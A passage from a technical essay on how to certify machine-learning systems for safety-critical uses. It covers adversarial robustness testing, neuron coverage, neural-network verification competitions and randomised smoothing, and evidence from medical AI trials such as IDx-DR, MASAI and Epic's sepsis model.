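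As with other synthetic images, a failure is worth investigating, but a pass is weaker evidence because the formula leaves out effects such as droplets on the lens and the glare of lamps in mist. A pass is weaker evidence still if the team trained the network on the same corruption. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) that networks trained on one kind of image noise could beat people on it and still do badly on another kind that looks much the same. A certifier should therefore withhold some types of corruption, as well as some images, from the developers.

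Camera faults are easier to simulate accurately, because engineers know how cameras fail. Engineers can black out part of the image, add specks of dirt or switch off pixels, and passing these tests is fairly good evidence that the network can handle those faults. But a camera can also freeze and keep sending the same clear picture of an empty taxiway. The network will correctly output "no sign" each time, so no test on single images can reveal the fault. Another part of the system has to detect that the picture is old.

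### Attacks, and defences that failed

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to cause an error. It works by adding up many tiny effects. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 150,528 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01 and adds the results. If every value moves by 1/255 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.015. If an attacker chooses each direction to match the sign of the weight, the total shifts by 5.9. Deep networks are not linear, but they behave similarly when the input changes only slightly, so a network can pass tests with random noise and still be easy to fool.

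In projected gradient descent, the standard attack, the attacker calculates how the network's error would change with each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, pulls any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and repeats.

A successful attack proves that the detector can make an error, because anyone can run it on the altered image and see the wrong answer. It doesn't show how often such errors will occur. In Pai's sum, e(x) is 1 for that image, but P(x) may be practically zero unless somebody wants to fool the detector. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one method and a limited number of steps, found no errors.

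Researchers have repeatedly concluded, wrongly, that a system was safe because the attacks they tried had failed. In 2016, the inventors of defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network to smooth its outputs, reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95 percent to under 0.5 percent. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, then presented stronger attacks that succeeded every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which they wrote with Anish Athalye, examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. Images that could fool the networks still existed, and new attacks that didn't need an accurate gradient broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

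By 2020, designers of defences against adversarial examples knew that they should test their work with attacks tailored to it. The designers of thirteen published defences had tried to do this, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The strength of a failed attack as evidence therefore depends on who carried it out. A certifier should give most weight to failed attacks by people who know exactly how the defence works and gain nothing from its success.

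RobustBench, a public leaderboard, addresses part of the problem by running the same four attacks on every network. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacks change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported a network that classified about 94 percent of unaltered images correctly and about 74 percent under attack. They predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 percent however much computing power developers added. Human accuracy also levelled off near 90 percent, because some of the altered images no longer look like the original object.

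Results on such benchmarks may not carry over to airport cameras. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and found little variety in their data sets and types of model.

### Neuron coverage

None of these tests includes a rule for when to stop. Testers of conventional software use structural coverage for this, and *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage as a counterpart for neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

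Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as covered. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which one input produces an output above 0 in four of six neurons, which is 67 percent coverage. With a threshold of 0.75, only one neuron counts and coverage is 17 percent.

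The tool DeepXplore searches for errors without needing labelled test data. It takes an input on which several networks trained for the same task agree, then alters it until one network disagrees with the rest. It also tries to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. Pei and colleagues ran it on 15 networks, which recognised digits and photographs, steered cars or detected malicious files. The tool found thousands of disagreements, including a slightly darkened road scene in which a steering network turned right, toward a guardrail, instead of left.

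The evidence for neuron coverage itself was weaker. Ten random inputs executed all the code in each of the 15 networks but covered at most 34 percent of the neurons, so neuron coverage at least distinguished small test sets from large ones. In a digit recogniser, two images of the same digit had about 74 active neurons in common, compared with about 46 for two images of different digits. But when DeepXplore was set to optimise for coverage as well as disagreement, it found fewer disagreements in all three trials, for example 776 instead of 871. The altered images were more varied, which Pei and colleagues considered worth the loss.

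Researchers soon questioned whether coverage shows how well a network has been tested. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of a network's neurons, and reports that some faults were still undetected after coverage reached 100 percent. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that tools like DeepXplore probably found faults because they searched for adversarial images, and that coverage contributed little.

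Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea most thoroughly. They added a reward for activating more neurons to two standard attacks, and varied its strength to produce test sets with different coverage. This gave 2,095 test sets for eight networks, with over 200,000 images in total. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded, only two were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic, with negative correlations between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 cases.

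Some of the negative results are unsurprising, since adding a second goal to an attack usually makes it worse at the first. The study also counted only adversarial errors as defects, so coverage could still indicate other faults, but nobody who proposes neuron coverage as a stopping rule has shown that it does. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) summarises an independent comparison, *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020). The comparison found that tests guided by coverage exposed fewer defects than ordinary gradient attacks and improved robustness less.

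Later measures are meant to capture something more meaningful. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) focus on the neurons that matter most to a network's decisions, and report that their measure helps to judge how varied a test set is in meaning. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) look at the distribution of outputs across a whole layer. These measures probably capture variety better, but a more varied test set does not necessarily find more faults. They also lack the main advantage of code coverage, because an inactive neuron, unlike an unexecuted line, rarely leads an engineer to a particular mistake.

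### Bounding a network by hand

A proof can cover every image within ε of a given image, which no number of tests can do. A program called a verifier searches for such a proof by calculating limits on the network's output. Most of the networks that verifiers handle are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

Take a network with two such neurons, a and b, and one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1:

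a = max(0, x + 1)
b = max(0, x)
y = 1 + a − 2b

Suppose the network reports a sign whenever y is positive, and an engineer wants to prove that it always does. The crudest method tracks only the range of each neuron. Since a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, y is at least 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. This bound is correct but too low to prove that y is always positive, because it combines a = 0 with b = 1, and no single x produces both.

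A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Because x + 1 is never negative here, a is exactly x + 1, and so y = 2 + x − 2b. The graph of b is flat up to zero and then rises. A straight line joining its two ends never passes below it, so b ≤ (x + 1)/2. Substituting this gives

y ≥ 2 + x − (x + 1) = 1,

and the proof is complete.

In larger networks, these straight lines are often too loose. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases at a neuron that might be on or off. If x is negative, b = 0 and y = 2 + x. If x is positive, b = x and y = 2 − x. In both cases y is between 1 and 2, which is the exact range. But each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Modern verifiers therefore use lines first, split only where the lines are inconclusive, and drop each case as soon as a bound settles it. They finish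 with a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

The first major success was with ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system that also appeared in the MLEAP project. Its designers had replaced a lookup table of about two gigabytes with 45 small networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs, five inputs for the state of the two aircraft and five outputs, the lowest of which determines the advice (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

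In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues adapted a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to handle ReLUs, splitting them into cases only when necessary. They wrote ten properties for the networks, including that the advice must not be "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking a property took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished.

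At the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within a time limit of under two minutes. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample shows that a network breaks the property as written, and engineers must then decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 16 main sets of problems, while the 2026 edition had eleven teams and 24 sets. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems. Vibecheck, which two people built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The winner's results on six sets show how much the difficulty varies.

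| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

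A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, which probably keeps most neurons either always on or always off. The transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

The traffic-sign results are the most relevant to the airport detector. Two of the three networks correctly classified over 95 percent of ordinary German test images, yet no verifier proved robustness for any of the 45 problems. The networks are unusual because their weights are restricted to two values, and the problems came from only a few images per network, but good test accuracy evidently gave no assurance of local robustness.

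Proofs give a lower limit on the share of images a network classifies correctly under attack, and successful attacks give an upper limit. One network in Ladner and colleagues' paper classified 85.4 percent of 10,000 small photographs correctly. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, the verification program α,β-CROWN proved that 60.3 percent of the images would keep their correct answers, and it ran out of time on another 14.3 percent. The true share for these images is therefore between 60.3 and 74.6 percent. Extending this result to new images requires random sampling and a confidence interval, as for any other test score.

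### Mistakes by the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. Vibecheck made no such error in the main competition.

The true number of errors may be higher, because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless some tool produces a counterexample. The tool SobolBox reports a property as proved when a search through sampled inputs finds no violation. Its author calls these results unsound, but they earned full points when nobody refuted them. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the overall winner proved 123. The designers of that set had removed images they could find an attack on, so the lack of counterexamples is weak support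 for the other 77 reported proofs.

Two sets of problems address this weakness, one whose correct answers the designers all know in advance and another where they have planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. A more complete remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a smaller, simpler program can check it. The organisers want to require this eventually. It would also suit EASA's more lenient treatment of tools whose output is independently verified.

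Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the aircraft's computer rounds after each operation. In the two-neuron example, y is never below 1, so tiny rounding errors could not change the answer. They might if the proof had shown only that y stays above 0.0000001. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the margin exceeds the rounding error on the installed computer, or use a verifier that accounts for rounding.

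### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large to verify, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter offered another route in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They add random noise to an image many times, run the network on each noisy copy and take the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the same answer to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, that answer wins the vote for every image within a distance

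R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Moving the image by a distance r, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, the boundary between answers is flat and perpendicular to the direction of the move, and the winning share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

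With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size could turn one pixel value from black to white. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, it would change each by only 0.003, less than one brightness step.

The theorem is exact, but p has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate is statistical. If 990 of 1,000 copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.976 with 99.9 percent confidence, and the certified distance is 0.99. If 99,000 of 100,000 do, the certified distance rises to about 1.15. Even if all 100,000 agreed, the method could not certify more than about 1.9.

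The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so a detector that handles ten images a second and uses 1,000 copies of each image needs 10,000 runs of the network every second. Noise makes the images harder to recognise as well. Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49 percent of ImageNet photographs at a distance of 0.5.

### What a proof covers

A proof covers the stated property of the network as the verifier represents it. The properties used are often far from the ones that concern a certifier. In one set of competition problems about indoor robots, the verifier must determine whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves. The winner settled 99 of 100 problems, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, which is less than an aircraft's camera will shake.

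Engineers can state some larger changes precisely. In the fog formula, the picture depends on one number, the fog's thickness, once the clear image, the distances and the fog's colour are fixed. A verifier could therefore try to prove that the detector finds a sign in every simulated fog up to some thickness. Another approach is to join the network to a second one that generates images. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A generator produces the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Verifiers settled all 60 problems.

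Both approaches make progress by replacing millions of pixels with a few meaningful quantities. But the resulting theorem is about simulated fog or generated images, and somebody has to test whether these resemble real ones. If the generator never produces glare from wet concrete or a plastic sheet blown across a sign, the proof doesn't cover them. People also can't write a property for an object they haven't thought of. How much a proof should count toward approval of the whole system depends on the rest of the safety argument.

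### Tasks with a few inputs

Supporters of formal verification reply that many safety-critical networks do not take images as input. ACAS Xu receives distances, angles and speeds, and engineers can state the permitted range of each. A property can then cover a whole region of the operating domain instead of only the area around each test case. One property used for networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts requires the estimate to move in the right direction as the readings change.

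Some proofs cover a system's behavior over time. In one set of 12 control problems, the verifier has to prove or disprove that a system starting in a safe state will stay in one, for every state in a bounded range. The winning verifier settled all 12, proving six and disproving six. Each proof includes equations or a network that represents how the machine moves, so it holds for the real machine only as far as that model is accurate.

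The reply is right about such tasks, but ten properties do not fully specify collision avoidance, and a network could satisfy all ten and still give poor advice in situations they don't cover. ACAS Xu is unusual in that engineers can also compare the network with the original table, which gives the intended answer across the domain. For a function without such a table, they have to decide when the list of properties is long enough.

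Even the sign detector contains a task of this kind. Its counting rule receives 12 yes-or-no answers, which have only 4,096 possible combinations. A computer can go through them all and check that the rule confirms a sign whenever there are six or more detections, and only then. Engineers have no such list of cases for the step from photograph to detection, so they have to rely mainly on tests for it.

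## Trials in the setting of use: the record from medicine

A team can run all of the earlier tests in an office, on inputs already collected or generated, whereas a prospective trial takes place where people will use the system. Before enrolling patients, the investigators freeze the system and decide what kind of patient to include, how to measure success and what result counts as a pass. The patients are new, so their data cannot have leaked into training. Ordinary staff operate the equipment and make the mistakes they usually make. The investigators can also follow the patients for years and record who becomes ill.

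Medicine has the longest record of such trials for learned systems, but few products have been through a trial that measured patients' health. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports the figures for the United States. The usual route to the American market, 510(k) clearance, requires a manufacturer to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

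### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR is an AI system that takes two photographs of each eye and reports, without a doctor checking the answer, whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR, the first AI system the agency had allowed to make a diagnosis by itself. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial.

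Between January and July 2017, ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the system's output. An outside firm held the locked software and the results until the end, so IDx could not try several versions and report the best.

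The trial's two main measures were sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the disease whom the system detects. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system clears.

| | Preset goal | Value to rule out | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

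The system detected 173 of 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. (The percentages in the table come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from these counts.) Both results exceeded their goals, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85 percent, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity is above that level. The formal test only had to rule out values below 75 percent, which it did by a wide margin.

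Of the 892 patients who completed the trial, 73 are missing from these figures. Forty had no complete grading from Wisconsin. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results assuming the system had been wrong about all 40, and sensitivity fell to 80.7 percent. The system rejected the photographs of the other 33 as too poor, and ten of those patients had the disease. Counting those ten as misses too would lower sensitivity to about 77 percent, and a trial of this size could then no longer rule out a true sensitivity of 75 percent. That would be harsh, because a clinic can send anyone without a usable photograph to a specialist.

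Partway through the trial, the clinics began to seek out patients with high blood sugar, as the protocol allowed, to enroll enough people with the disease. The analysis corrected specificity for this change but not sensitivity. The system found 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight and 136 of the other 160 with the disease. So if the extra recruits had more severe disease than usual, the sensitivity of 87.2 percent is somewhat too high for a clinic's ordinary patients.

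An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory data set, so the share of missed cases rose from 3 to about 13 percent in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several causes. Novices took the trial's photographs, and its patients were selected less narrowly. The laboratory labels also came from the same flat photographs the system used, whereas the Wisconsin readers could see swelling in their stereoscopic pictures. Part of the drop therefore came from the trial's more accurate labels, since a case that the laboratory labels omitted could not be counted as a miss.

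Whether a sensitivity of 87 percent is good enough depends on the alternative. Earlier studies that used the same grading standard found sensitivities of 33 to 73 percent for ophthalmologists examining eyes directly, though the patients were different. The trial did not measure whether anyone kept their sight as a result, which depends on whether patients go to the specialist and get treatment.

### The MASAI trial of breast screening

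A randomised trial can compare a system with current practice because it assigns people to one or the other by chance, so the two groups otherwise differ only by luck. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

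*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the trial's three analyses. The first, which covered about 80,000 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The full trial found a significant difference, 6.4 compared with 5.0, and the radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do with AI.

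Finding more cancers is useful only if they include the dangerous ones. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

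The investigators had decided in advance that AI would be acceptable if it raised the rate by no more than 20 percent. The data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so the trial narrowly passed. This is a useful result for a method that saves radiologists so much time. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the rate was about 12 percent lower with AI, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

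Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, with no change in specificity. In a screening trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%
without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

Most of the improvement comes from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would have appeared years later, and some might never have caused harm. A method that found many harmless cancers would also score well on this formula. As Sánchez points out, none of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of such harmless cancers. Fewer invasive interval cancers occurred with AI (75 against 89), which is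 encouraging, but the investigators present that comparison only as a description.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

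In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, meaning a test by people other than the developer on their own patients. They compared the model's scores from about 38,000 past hospital stays with what happened to the patients, rather than running a trial. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis and still raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only 12 percent of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

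The change of hospital explains only part of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. But Epic's definition is a poor fit for a hospital, which is paying for warnings about patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed.

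The original model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise the score meant to alert the doctor. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model did no better than chance when given only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations at other hospitals with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and got an AUC of 0.65.

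Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, starting when each system switched it on. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, which kept running in the background without alerting anyone, did worse at every site.

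The new version still needs a good deal of local work. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have missed many more patients. At the settings that caught 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of patients with alerts developed sepsis. The AUCs above treat each hospital visit as one case, but nurses and doctors respond to individual alerts. When each score was tested on whether it predicted sepsis within the next four hours, Michigan's AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.82. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

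An alert can also increase its own chance of being scored as correct, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert might prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change when the new version was introduced and the hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts. Their study was not designed to test whether the alerts saved lives.

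Hospitals are not required to stop using a system when a published study finds that it performs poorly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

### Missing validation and recalls

If trials find problems that laboratory tests miss, devices that skip trials should cause more trouble later. Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 950 FDA-cleared devices (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices in 182 recall events, 109 of which were due to errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 percent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

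The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices made by publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6 percent of those with a clinical study and 7.8 percent of those without one. The two studies used largely the same FDA list, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

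Neither result proves that validation prevents recalls, partly because devices differ in what can go wrong with them. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combine software with hardware, such as scanners, but only 2.1 percent of stand-alone programs. Suppose validation has no effect and, to use invented figures, 80 percent of unvalidated devices include hardware but only 20 percent of validated ones do. With recall rates rounded to 12 and 2 percent, manufacturers would still recall 10 percent of unvalidated devices and 4 percent of validated ones. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for hardware.

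After accounting for hardware and many other features, Ren and colleagues found that devices with no information about a clinical study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with such information, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52. They count this as a higher risk because their analysis put the probability of a higher risk at 80 percent or more, which is a low threshold.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of faults in devices. A recall happens only after somebody notices a fault and the company acts, so a widely sold device from a large company may have more recalls partly because more people are watching it. The original Epic model performed poorly for years without being recalled. Some recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which a study of diagnostic accuracy would probably not have revealed. Careful companies may both run trials and make fewer mistakes of other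 kinds. Both studies relied on public documents, so they counted a company that tested its device but published nothing as having no evidence.

IDx-DR and the Epic model are a better reason to require tests in the setting of use. In both cases, investigators retested the same or nearly the same system under more realistic conditions and found errors that the earlier figures had not shown. To learn how many recalls such tests prevent, researchers could judge which of the faults behind past recalls a trial would have exposed.

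### Approving updates in advance

A trial result, like a test score, applies only to the version of the software that was tested. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. For interval cancers the shares were almost equal, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent. The newer version is probably at least as good, but no randomised trial has shown how radiologists would perform with it.

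Repeating a trial for every update would be too slow, so the FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new marketing application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Unlike the Pre-Cert pilot, which appraised companies, a plan covers specified changes to one device.

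For example, a plan for an eye-disease detector might allow retraining for a new camera if the new version finds at least 85 percent of cases among 400 newly photographed patients with the disease. The FDA would approve this test before anyone knew the result, which is one of the strengths of a trial. But such a plan could also rely on stored images, which become a weaker test each time the team reuses them. A fixed minimum score also prevents performance from slipping a little with each update. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the one before, ten updates could lose ten points.

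Some changes are large enough to need a new trial. The maker of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, later paired an improved system with a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a prospective study of this combination at eight clinics in 2023.

Performance can also change while the software stays the same, because patients, cameras and habits change. On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in practice, including how to detect and correct changes over time, according to Covington (2025), another law firm. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* states that it is for discussion only and is not guidance, and the agency appears to have issued no guidance on the subject by late 2026. The American Hospital Association replied that oversight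 should focus on higher-risk devices and that the agency should address hospitals' lack of resources for monitoring, according to 24x7. Hospitals without those resources would struggle to do the local checks that Wong and colleagues recommend.

### Rare harms and the clinician's share

MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and reported on interval cancers in January 2026. It recorded only about 175 interval cancers among nearly 106,000 women. If AI lowers the rate from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, for a total eleven times MASAI's, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

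Trials are even less able to detect rarer harms. If none of 900 patients in a trial suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be about 1 in 300. That rate may be acceptable for a device that refers people to an eye doctor, but it is far above the targets for aircraft. Trials are most useful for measuring frequent outcomes, such as missed diagnoses and false alarms.

The population and setting studied also limit the conclusions. MASAI took place in one national screening programme, with one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and the investigators say the results need to be confirmed in other countries. With the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the share of alerted patients who developed sepsis was twice as high at one health system as at another, so one hospital's figures do not reliably predict another's.

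Most trials also measure clinicians and software together. This is usually an advantage for approval, because patients experience the combined result, and nobody can calculate that from the software's accuracy. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Doctors with access scored 76 percent, doctors without it 74 percent, and the model alone 92 percent. A certifier who saw only the model's score would have expected a much larger benefit.

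The drawback is that it is hard to tell how much each part of an intervention contributed to a combined result. MASAI changed both how many radiologists read each mammogram and what they saw on the screen. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on a newer trial, ScreenTrustMRI, in which AI selected women with clear mammograms but a high risk of cancer for MRI scans. Any benefit depended on the scans as well as on the selection.

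Clinicians may also change after the trial ends. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so something other than the adoption of AI may have caused the fall. If the cause was a loss of skill, patients examined while the software is out of service would be worse off than before the clinic bought it.

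## What a record of operation can show

A trial ends after a few hundred or a few thousand cases, while a system in service may handle millions a year. The cases in service also come from real use, including conditions that nobody thought to put in a test set. But certifiers must decide whether to approve a system before most of this record exists, and the failures they fear most are so rare that even a long record may contain none.

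### The length of a failure-free run

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To rule out a failure rate of p or worse with 95 percent confidence, an assessor needs a run so long that a system this bad would get through it only 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives

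n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p.

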